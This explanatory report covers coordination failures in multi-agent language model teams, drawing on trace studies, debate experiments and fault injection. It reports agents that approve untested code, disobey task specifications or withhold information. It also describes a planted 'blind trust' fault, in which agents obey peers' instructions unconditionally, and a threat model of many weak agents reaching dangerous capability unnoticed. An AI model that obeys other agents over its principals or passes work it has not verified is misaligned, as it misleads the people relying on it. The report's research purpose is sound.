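# Coordination failures in teams of language model agents, and how far they limit what many agents can do together

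## How teams of language model agents are built, and what their aggregate capability means

A team of language model agents is a group of running copies of one or more language models that exchange information while working on the same task. Developers use such teams to write software, search the web and analyse documents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) defines team members as agents that coordinate by splitting the task, specialising and sending each other messages. Several leading AI companies now offer coding products that work this way. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the heaviest users of the coding agent Codex within OpenAI, at the 99th percentile of daily active users, regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. That figure does not separate teams from agents on unrelated jobs, which have nothing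 to coordinate.

### Agents, instances and scaffolds

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The model retains nothing between calls, so whatever it needs to know about a job must be in the text it receives.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, such as a web search or a command on a computer. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and chooses again. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, put this as an equation: agent equals model plus harness, "harness" being another word for scaffold. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards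 a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop formally. At step $t$ an agent with history $h_t$ takes an action $a_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the history grows:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

The sign $\oplus$ appends the new pair to the record. Once the record outgrows the context window, the scaffold has to cut part of it, so an agent that has read forty long documents may no longer have the first ones in its context.

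An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. Ten instances of the same model share everything the model learned in training, but not what each has read since. If one instance finds a fact, the other nine lack it until the scaffold passes it to them.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three reasons to use more than one agent: to keep irrelevant material out of an agent's context, to search in parallel, and to give each agent a set of tools small enough for it to handle. In its example of the first, a customer-support agent needs one fact from an order history of more than 2,000 tokens, so a second agent reads the history and returns 50 to 100 tokens. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, write messages and summarise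 results for each other.

### One market report, three teams

Suppose a maker of home batteries asks for a report on its prospects in Asia and Europe, and mentions in passing that it sells only small units.

In an orchestrator-worker system, one agent, the lead, receives this request, splits the job by region and starts two workers, each with a written brief. The workers see their briefs but not the conversation that led to them. According to *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Anthropic's manual for teams in its coding agent, a new teammate loads the project's standing instructions and the lead's prompt, but not the lead's conversation history. So if the lead forgets to write that the client sells only small units, neither worker can know it. Each worker reads perhaps a hundred thousand tokens of web pages and returns a summary of a page or two. The lead combines the two summaries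 without seeing the web pages.

Almost everything in such a team passes through the lead. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), every agent had a tool for messaging any other. In teams of the strongest model, under one set of working instructions, 84% of messages still went from workers to the lead. Workers messaged each other less than once per task, even when told to collaborate. If the Europe worker learns that a Chinese supplier is about to cut prices, the Asia worker will hear of it only if the lead sees the connection and passes it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the lead an information bottleneck for this reason.

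A role-based system divides the job by kind of work. One agent gathers documents, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth writes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar team for a financial report, in which agent A delegates and later writes the summary, B searches for news and company filings, C pulls revenue and net income out of the filings, and D runs code to find trends. This team combines roles with a lead, and no single member can produce the report alone. In a role-based system, each agent mostly sees what the one before it produced. The analyst in the battery project gets a table of sales, perhaps without the footnote explaining that a manufacturer had changed how it counts units. Anthropic compares the effect to a game of telephone. In one of its experiments, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester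 and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

A peer team has no manager or assigned parts, and every agent receives the client's full request. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest published design. Its agents are identical and have separate contexts, but they share a file system with a log that anyone can add to. Before starting, each agent claims a numbered slot by creating a directory, which only one agent can do for each slot, and declares an approach that differs from those already claimed. In the battery project, one agent might take Asian demand and another European regulation. When the second posts that new fire rules favour small units, the first can read this at once and look for similar rules in Japan, without a lead agent having to notice the link. But no agent is responsible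 for the whole result. Two agents may follow the same line of research, and Anthropic warns that agents can get stuck in loops, replying to each other's findings and using up tokens without converging.

Products mix these designs. A Claude Code team has a lead, but its members can also message each other by name, and they claim jobs from a shared list. A file lock stops two of them from claiming the same job at once.

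### Four layouts and what they cost

Experiments need more clearly defined types of team than products do. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four team layouts that differ in whether there is an orchestrator and whether the other agents can talk to each other. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents, $s$ the maximum number of steps an agent takes in a round, $r$ the number of rounds an orchestrator runs, $d$ the number of debate rounds and $p$ the number of rounds of exchange between peers.

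| Layout | Who talks to whom | How the team reaches an answer | Growth in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | The agent answers | $s$ |
| Independent | Each agent to a collector at the end | The collector joins the outputs without comparing them | $ns + 1$ |
| Centralized | The orchestrator with each worker | The orchestrator reviews and combines | $rns + r$ |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The agents debate towards a consensus | $dns + 1$ |
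| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, and some workers with each other | The orchestrator combines after exchanges between peers | $rns + r + p$ |

The formulas describe growth and leave out constants, so the following counts are only illustrative. With ten steps per agent, four agents and three rounds, a single agent makes 10 calls, an independent team 41, a decentralized team 121 and a centralized team 123. Calls rise in proportion to agents and to rounds, so doubling both quadruples the number of calls. Reading can grow faster. If every agent in a decentralized team reads every other agent's message, a round involves 12 readings for four agents and 90 for ten. Kim and colleagues measured a coordination overhead, relative to the single agent, of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized, 285% for centralized and 515% for hybrid ones.

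An orchestrator-worker system is centralized. A peer team is decentralized, although Kim and colleagues' agents debate in fixed rounds while Park and colleagues' agents post whenever they have something to share. Roles are a separate choice and can be combined with any layout. In the "independent" layout, the collector only joins the agents' outputs, so poor outputs go into the result along with good ones. This is easily confused with running several agents separately and keeping the best result, which is usually a much stronger method.

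### Best@k and team@k

Best@k is the best result among $k$ agents that work without contact. Identifying that result requires a verifier, an automatic way to score each one. In an example from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected score of one run is the mean, 5.4. The best of two is 7.1, averaged over every possible pair, and the best of all five is 9. The expected best score rises because more runs make a high score more likely, not because any agent has improved.

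For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, Park and colleagues compute best@k from a pool of $N$ runs with $c$ successes:

$$\text{best@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ runs drawn from the pool fail. One of the tests was a game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won it in 6 of 64 solo runs, so its best@5 is 39.9%.

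Team@k is the result of $k$ agents that can communicate while they work. On the same game, teams of five won all 20 trials. On another game, the solo agent never won in 64 runs, so best@5 is zero, but teams of five won 65% of the time. Over all 25 games, team@5 was 8.0% and best@5 was 2.2%, and matching the team of five took 33 independent agents. The totals are low because the experiment deliberately used an older model. Newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra, succeed so easily on this benchmark that there would have been nothing to compare.

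Comparing a team with the best of the same number of independent agents separates the benefit of communication from the benefit of extra attempts. On a machine-learning task that Wang and colleagues used, one agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Of the team's gain of about 27 points over a single agent, 17 came from extra attempts and 10 from communication.

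Two groups with the same number of agents can use different amounts of compute. The teams tested by Park and colleagues wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, and the independent agents performed better at small budgets. A comparison at matched compute gives both sides the same total budget, which researchers may count in tokens, steps, hours or money.

### Aggregate capability

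Aggregate capability is what a set of instances can achieve together. For a given model, it has a definite value only when the number of agents $n$, the total budget $B$, the scaffold $S$ and the task $T$ are all fixed. We can write it as $C(n, B, S, T)$, the expected score under those conditions.

Wang and colleagues show how much the scaffold alone can change aggregate capability. They ran 100 agents, all instances of the same 27-billion-parameter model, for 12 hours each. On a task of turning mathematics into a form that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100. When the agents were arranged as ten separate teams of ten, the best team scored 54.8. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. There are thus at least three answers to what 100 copies of this model can do, depending on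 how they are organized. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect for compute in general. On some benchmarks, scores changed with how the evaluators split the same compute budget between longer runs and more parallel ones. The paper recommends reporting capability over a range of budgets instead of at one.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conjectures that, given enough compute, the collective intelligence of future coordinated AI systems may scale with the number of agents and the density of their interaction. Measurements by Wang and colleagues give this limited support. Larger teams did better up to a point, but a single team scored lower on all four tasks with 100 agents than with 64.

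A simpler approach multiplies one agent's output by the number of copies. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, is a careful example based on the 2025 model GPT-5. It estimates that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and divides this by the number of tokens that match a human working day. The result is roughly 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The figure covers only tasks that AI can already perform. Even for those tasks, it counts labour done in parallel, so it suits work such as millions of separate customer queries but does not measure how much those workers could do on one large project.

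### Coordination failures, and why they matter for risk

The gap between a team's actual output and one agent's output multiplied by the number of agents comes largely from coordination failures, which are losses caused by how agents divide, share, check or combine work rather than by one agent's inability to do its part. Suppose one agent reports sales for Asia, another reports sales for Europe, and a lead agent adds the two figures. If the Asia agent misreads its sales table, the error comes from a lack of skill. If the Asia agent reports correctly in dollars and the Europe agent correctly in euros, but the lead adds the figures without converting them, the error is a coordination failure. A rough way to tell the two apart is to give the failed part of the task to a single agent, along with everything the team knew, and attribute the failure to coordination if that agent succeeds.

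Kim and colleagues found a clear example of coordination failure in a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. Coordination failures are sometimes hard to separate from limits in individual ability, since writing a good brief is also a skill and a better model may write better ones. This report still counts losses from a poor brief as coordination failures, because they would not occur if one agent did the whole job.

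People who assess the risks of AI can underestimate or overestimate what a team of agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most safety methods assume a single powerful system, and that a network of weaker agents could become able to solve tasks that no member can solve alone, perhaps without anyone promptly noticing. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a blog post from early 2026, describes one way this could happen. Long software projects tend to break down into shorter pieces, so once agents can reliably do, say, 80-hour tasks, manager agents might divide a project of any size among workers who each see a fragment of it and keep good records. In that case, a test showing that one agent cannot sustain a year-long project understates the danger from many short-lived instances. The post's author doubts that the scheme will fully work, because dividing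 a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who cannot see the whole might itself be a two-month task. To the extent that this doubt is right, multiplying one agent's output by the number of copies overstates what they can do together.

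## What studies of failed runs have found

Researchers learn how teams of agents fail mainly by reading traces, the full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. Most later work builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They gathered more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The agents wrote programs, solved mathematics problems and did general assistant tasks. They ran on GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, so the study's numbers describe models that are now several generations old. Its list of failure modes has remained more useful, and researchers were still working with it in autumn 2026.

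### The Berkeley taxonomy

Expert annotators built the list of 14 failure modes, in three groups, from 150 of the traces, revising their categories as they read. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four groups, so the boundaries between categories are partly a matter of choice.

To check that the categories meant the same thing to different people, the annotators compared their labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

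$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters when a failure mode is rare. If two people each tick a mode at random in 10% of traces, they will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. The Berkeley annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high. However, a language model labelled most of the dataset. Its accuracy against the experts was 94%, which is not corrected for chance.

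The latest version of the paper, from October 2025, gives these shares:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
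| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

These are shares of labels, not of runs, and one run can have several labels.

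ChatDev, a role-based system that imitates a software company, provided clear examples from two of the groups. When asked for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Ke8", it produced a program that required pairs of board coordinates instead. This is a failure to obey the task specification, which belongs to the system design group. In the verification group, ChatDev's reviewing agents approved a chess program because the code compiled. They had not tested it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that appeared once someone played.

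*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) gives an example of misalignment between agents from the Berkeley dataset. It comes from a run of AppWorld, whose agents operate apps for a user. The agent in charge of the music service Spotify needed an access token, a temporary key that proves a login. The supervisor agent had been dealing with account passwords and did not realize that the Spotify agent needed something else. Both agents could have done their parts if the supervisor had kept track of what the Spotify agent needed.

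Many summaries, including the July 2026 review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), still give the shares from an earlier version of the paper, which were about 42% for system design, 37% for misalignment and 21% for verification. In the latest version, the share for misalignment is about five percentage points lower. The shares pool all the traces, so they depend on how many came from each framework and model, and a five-point shift between versions is weak evidence about agent teams in general.

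The study also reports failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for seven multi-agent systems on benchmarks. This range is widely repeated as the failure rate of multi-agent systems in production. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, repeats it this way and calls the seven systems "production frameworks". The frameworks ran on different benchmarks, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. Nor do the rates show how often a team built on a 2026 model will fail a company's customers.

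### How much of this is coordination?

The four most common modes in the table are repeating steps, acting against one's own reasoning, not knowing when to stop and disobeying the specification. They make up 53% of all labels, and an agent working alone can do all four. Albayaydh and colleagues describe studies of single agents that got stuck in loops, read the same files again and repeated tool calls that had already failed. Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and overstepping a role clearly need a second agent, and these three modes together account for about 4% of labels.

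Coordination may have caused more than 4% of the failures. A team may repeat a step because one agent was never told that another had finished it, and the failure would still be labeled "repeating steps". Running the same task with a single agent could show whether coordination was the cause, but the Berkeley labels don't include such a comparison for each run. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often gain little over single agents on popular benchmarks, but this concerns average scores and doesn't explain any particular failure.

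Even the misalignment group contains many cases that are hard to call coordination failures. Ishfaq and Melo searched the dataset for runs in which one agent failed to account for what another knew or intended. Of the 423 misalignment traces in their first inventory, they set aside 258 from AG2's mathematics tasks. In those runs, the solver's only partner was a proxy that executed its code, which by the definition of an agent used here is closer to one agent with a tool than to a team. They had examined only eight of the 258, and all eight fitted this description, so the exclusion is plausible but rests on a small sample.

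They then coded 242 misalignment traces from other frameworks and found that only 39 clearly contained the kind of failure they were looking for. Their criteria were strict because they wanted test questions with a definite answer, so a run that didn't meet them could still involve poor coordination. One ChatDev run shows why these failures are hard to classify. The user had asked for a program operated by typed commands, but the framework's settings called for a graphical interface. The Berkeley researchers labelled this misalignment between agents, but a mistaken setting had at least helped to cause it, and better communication might not have prevented it.

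Annotators working from traces can also undercount failures. When an agent leaves out something another agent needed, the trace shows only an ordinary message, and the annotator must notice what is missing. The low share for withheld information, 0.85%, may partly reflect this difficulty. Experiments that deliberately split the necessary facts among agents can measure these omissions directly.

### What the repairs gained

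Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems without changing the underlying model. Comparing runs from before and after these changes gives better evidence about causes than the labels do, because only the design of the team differs.

ChatDev solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25%). Clearer role specifications raised this to 11, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. A separate repair, which added a check of the program against the overall goal, raised it to 13, a gain of 15.6 points. With so few tasks, one standard error on a score of 25% is nearly 8 points, so the first gain could easily be luck and the second is only suggestive. On simpler coding problems, where ChatDev already solved about nine in ten, the repairs added at most two points. Better prompts raised AG2's accuracy on mathematics problems from about 84% to 89% with GPT-4o.

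Some failures therefore came from the design, and fairly simple changes removed them. But ChatDev still failed 19 of the 32 tasks with the better repair, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that most of the problem needed deeper changes than new prompts. The reason may equally be that GPT-4o could not write some of those programs, however the agents were arranged. Only a single-agent run on the same 32 tasks, with the same budget, could show which explanation is right.

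### Debates that end in the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent trace study, but it covers a narrower kind of team: debates among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion, and teams typically had three, five or seven members. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise its own answer for up to five rounds. If the agents still disagreed after that, a moderator chose an answer. Some teams also had a supervisor that asked questions during the debate.

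The tasks came from eight datasets covering medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, coding and questions whose answers draw on several documents. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of these had lasted more than one round. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the labelling. Three people each annotated a sample of 200 failed runs, and the automatic labels matched their agreed labels well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for fine ones.

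Pitre and colleagues found a moderator or hierarchy failure in 1,379 of the 3,211 failed runs, or 43%. This count includes several subtypes. The largest is unstable coordination, with 856 runs in which the group kept switching or drifting without settling on a shared direction. Weak oversight between rounds accounts for 348 runs. Failed aggregation or final selection accounts for 219, or 7% of all failed runs; in these, the last step produced a wrong answer although the agents had supplied usable signals. The name of the main category is a little misleading because, by these labels, the discussion had much more often gone astray before the final choice, and in a standard debate the moderator had no power to steer it.

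Two other labels were even more common. In 62% of failed runs the agents kept a wrong reading of the question after someone had offered a correction or an alternative, and in 60% they agreed too early. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the failure to correct mistakes, not the mistakes themselves.

To test this, they also labelled 500 successful debates, which the Berkeley study had not done. They adjusted the failed group to have the same mix of datasets as the successful one.

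| Type of error | Successful debates with the error | Failed debates with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreement and decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery from mistakes | 37% | 94% |

Of the successful debates, 91% contained at least one error, so finding an error in a failed run is not enough to explain why it failed. Part of the contrast in the lower rows follows from the definitions. A recovery failure means, roughly, that the group did not repair a mistake or keep the better answer, which is true of almost every debate that ends in a wrong answer. The labelling also differed, because the model was instructed to explain a failure when it labelled failed debates but was not told the outcome of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues note that, as a side effect, communication errors appeared more common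 in the successful debates (35% against 18%), and they advise interpreting only the large gaps.

Their own experiments weaken the case for coordination as the cause. They compared teams that faced the same questions but differed in one feature. On two datasets that require combining documents, letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made premature agreement and wrong readings rarer. Going from three agents to seven, adding roles, and adding a supervisor did not significantly change the failure rate, although a supervisor reduced switching between answers. Many of these groups seem to have agreed too early because they lacked the facts, but someone who had read only the traces would probably have tried to fix the debate.

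The study did not test a single agent for comparison, but the first round can serve as a substitute because the agents had not yet seen each other's answers. Across the six datasets without coding, the initial majority was right in about 39% of debates and the final answer in about 56%. Discussion turned a wrong majority into a right answer in 21% of debates and did the reverse in 4%. The medical questions exaggerate the gain, because the initial majority was right on only 7% of them and agents often gave no definite answer. But results also improved on four of the other five datasets. They got worse on the ethics dataset, where 12% of debates went from right to wrong and 3% went from wrong to right. Overall, this is fairly good evidence that communication helped on balance, at least compared with a vote after the first round. It does not show whether one agent using the same number of tokens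 would have done better.

Larger groups were more likely to overrule a correct minority. With three agents, a correct minority was overruled in 11% of debates and prevailed in 8%. With seven, it was overruled in 18% and prevailed in under 3%.

These results apply to debates about questions with a known answer. Pitre and colleagues did not study teams that share files or work on software for hours. Agents in those teams can also overwrite each other's work or lose track of what is finished. The models they tested are also much weaker than the best ones of December 2026. This matters because *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that different models failed in characteristically different ways.

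### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can also establish causes through fault injection, in which they run a working team, introduce one specific fault and measure how much worse the result becomes. Software engineers have long tested ordinary distributed systems this way. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in messages between agents, gives a practical reason to use the method on agent teams: many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

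In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in three systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight affect a single agent, for instance by deleting part of its memory or making it choose the wrong tool. The other seven, such as unclear roles or messages that go round in circles, affect the relations between agents. The researchers introduced the faults by changing an agent's prompt, rewriting its replies or redirecting its messages.

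In a summary of the results, Meiklejohn singles out a fault called blind trust, in which the prompt tells an agent to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. Under this fault, GPT-5, the stronger model, scored 6.3% for robustness, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn thinks GPT-5 did worse because it follows instructions more faithfully, including bad ones. The scores are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

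Team design also mattered. Systems that passed work down a line without ever returning it were very fragile, while those that went back over their work scored 79% to 91%. A shared message pool also protected against lost memory, since agents could look up what they had forgotten.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) inserted mistakes into the responses of one agent in a team. Across four tasks and six systems, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, in which one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two team structures. The researchers then let agents challenge each other's output and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. These defences recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

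Experiments that deliberately insert faults can show that a fault causes a loss, which trace labels cannot, but they do not show how often the fault arises by itself. Agents in ordinary use are seldom told to trust a colleague unconditionally, so a team may be extremely vulnerable to that fault yet rarely suffer from it. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to catch than natural ones. An inspector can correct an odd line that a researcher put into a message, but it may well accept a natural mistake made by a copy of itself.

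### Finding the agent responsible

To repair a team, developers need to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) credits Who&When, a collection of annotated failure logs from 2025, with defining the task as naming the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace of a failed run. Labeling failures by hand takes a lot of work, because someone has to read the whole trace and work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Who&When has only 184 annotated failures, drawn from 127 systems.

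A method called counterfactual replay does some of this by experiment. Suppose that in the previous section's battery project, the Asia worker misreads a table at step 12, the lead copies the figure at step 30 and a reviewer approves it at step 41. Researchers can correct step 12, rerun the later steps and see whether the report comes out right. If it does, step 12 was enough to cause the failure. AgenTracer, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned to find faulty steps from traces labelled partly by replay and partly by planting faults. *Aegis* uses planted errors to build a much larger collection of 9,533 runs, each labelled with the faulty agent and the kind of error. These labels are easy to produce because the researchers know what they inserted, but a tool trained on them may learn to recognise planted errors better than ordinary mistakes.

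In the battery example, correcting the reviewer's decision at step 41 would also have prevented the error in the report, as would having the lead look at the original table. There may be no fact about which of the three agents was the single cause, and it can be more useful to ask which correction would be easiest to make and would prevent similar failures. Language models vary from run to run, so a failed run may succeed on replay with nothing corrected. The researcher must therefore replay the run several times both with and without the correction, and compare how often each version succeeds.

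Asking a language model to read the trace and name the fault avoids having to replay runs, but the answers are unstable. *MAESTRO* gave three additional models the final output of each run and the correct answer, and they sometimes disagreed about the kind of failure. This is partly because failed runs often finish normally, without an error message to show where something went wrong. These models also saw only the final output, which did not always show that a run had failed to stop properly, although this counted as a failure while the run was under way.

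## Dividing the work and passing on information

Omissions tend to be hard to see in traces, so the best evidence about lost information comes from companies' accounts of what went wrong in the agent teams they built and what they changed, and from experiments in which researchers know exactly which agent holds which fact.

### What a handoff leaves out

In the battery project, the workers know only what the lead puts in their briefs. To write a good brief, the lead has to guess which details will matter before the work is done. Suppose the client mentioned that its batteries lack a certain German safety certificate. This looks like a side issue, so the lead leaves it out of the Europe worker's brief.

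The worker must decide whatever the brief leaves open, such as whether a "small" battery holds less than 5 kilowatt-hours or less than 10, and whether to count batteries sold or money spent. It makes a sensible choice, often without recording that it did so. The Asia worker, with a similar brief, may choose differently.

The worker's summary then leaves out nearly everything it has read. Most of what it omits doesn't matter, but the worker decides what to report based on what the brief asked for, so information missing from the brief tends to lead to related omissions in the summary. A worker that wasn't told about the missing certificate has little reason to report that German installers insist on one, and the lead can't tell from the summary that this fact is missing.

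Sending the worker everything would avoid much of this, but it would also fill the worker's context with material it mostly doesn't need.

### Briefs in Anthropic's research system

Anthropic ran into these problems while building the Research feature of its assistant Claude. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes an orchestrator-worker system in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 planned the work and workers running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 searched in parallel. On Anthropic's internal research tasks, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in relative terms, so if the single agent scored 40, the team would score about 76.

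One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The team divided the search among its workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. The job suits a team because it consists of separate look-ups, as Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, and no worker needs to know what another has found.

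The system performed worse when the lead wrote vague briefs. ZenML's *Building a Multi-Agent Research System for Complex Information Tasks*, a summary of Anthropic's account, gives the example "research the semiconductor shortage." According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, one worker researched the 2021 shortage, while two others repeated each other's searches about 2025 supply chains. The brief didn't specify a period or how the workers' tasks differed. Early versions of the system also started too many workers for simple questions.

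Anthropic's remedy was to teach the lead to write better briefs. Each brief should state an objective, the form of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the worker's task. The limits matter most for preventing duplication, because a worker can't see what the others are doing and has only the brief to keep it from repeating their work.

According to figures from Anthropic's post, quoted in the discussion *Evaluating the Hype*, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* reports that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. A large part of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from reading more, and a single agent with a larger token budget might have matched some of it, at least until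 its context window filled up.

### Decisions nobody wrote down

In the same week, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its main example is building a clone of Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird flies between green pipes. A manager asks one worker to build the background and another to build the bird. In the summary by *Cognition / Devin*, the first worker builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game, and the manager has to combine the two.

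Yan argued that sending both workers the user's original request isn't enough. By the time a real agent delegates, it has opened files, asked the user questions and received answers, and all of this affects how a worker should read its part of the job. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, recommends that every agent ideally get the full trace of what the others have done.

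Full traces still don't help workers that run at the same time, because one can't read a choice that another hasn't made yet. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes Yan's principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." For example, two workers building parts of the same user interface may pick different visual styles and component libraries, even though either worker's choices would be fine alone.

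Small chances of a mismatch add up quickly. If two workers make ten unstated choices that have to match, and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, they agree on all ten only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Real choices aren't independent, and copies of one model tend to choose alike, so the true figure may be a good deal higher, but it still falls as the number of linked choices grows.

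A handoff between two models can fail this way even when the job is very narrow. In 2024, many coding products had a large model describe a change to a file and a small, fast model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread the description when it was slightly ambiguous. Most developers have since switched to using one model to both decide on the change and make it.

Yan preferred a single agent that works through the task in order, or workers that run one after another, each reading everything its predecessor did. Both designs run out of context window on long tasks, so Cognition trained a small model to compress an agent's history into key details, events and decisions. A single agent avoids conflicts between parallel choices, but compressing its history is still a handoff, from the agent to its later self, and can drop the wrong detail just as a brief can.

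LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* reconciled seemingly opposite advice from Anthropic and Cognition by observing that teams of agents that mainly read are easier to build than teams that write. Claude Code's subagents followed this rule in June 2025, when they answered questions about code but did not write any.

The rule is only approximate. Floyd's version is better, because it depends on whether the parts carry decisions that affect each other. The battery workers only read, yet if one counts batteries and the other counts euros, the lead can't add their figures. Read-only workers can also return contradictory findings, according to jxnl.co, and the main agent must then choose between them without full context. Two agents that write unrelated programs, however, have little to agree on.

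### What the two companies said later

By April 2026, Yan had partly changed position. Cognition now holds that a narrower class of teams works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent at a time makes the changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the designs Cognition had put into use.

In one of them, a second copy of Devin reviews code that the first has written. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and about 58% of them are severe. Despite Yan's earlier advice to share everything, the reviewer does not get the programmer's history. Cognition's explanation is that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer who has to work backwards from the code will question things the programmer took for granted. The programmer then uses its knowledge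 of the user's wishes to discard findings that don't apply. We can't tell from the bug counts alone whether the fresh context helps. But the design suggests that Yan's advice was too simple, and that an agent looking for mistakes may do better without the reasoning that led to them.

In another design, a small, cheap model can consult a larger one. Cognition found it best for the small model to pass on a copy of its whole context and ask a broad question, like "what should I do?", because a narrow question reflects the small model's assumptions. If the small model hasn't opened an important file, the larger one would ideally tell it to read the file and ask again, but by default the larger model speculated about the file's contents. Results were disappointing when the small model was Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which was poor at judging when it needed help and what to ask. They were better when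 both models were strong.

For jobs that can take a week, a manager Devin splits the work and other Devins carry out the parts. This stretches the rule about single-threaded writes, since several agents write code at once, but each works on its own machine on a part that the manager has tried to separate from the rest. Cognition also gave its agents a tool for messaging any other agent. *The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's 2026 interview with Yan and another developer, reports that free messaging produced chaos. Even with a manager, a worker may discover something that should change what the others are doing, and Cognition has no reliable way to get it to them. The Chinese supplier's price cut in the battery example is a discovery of this kind.

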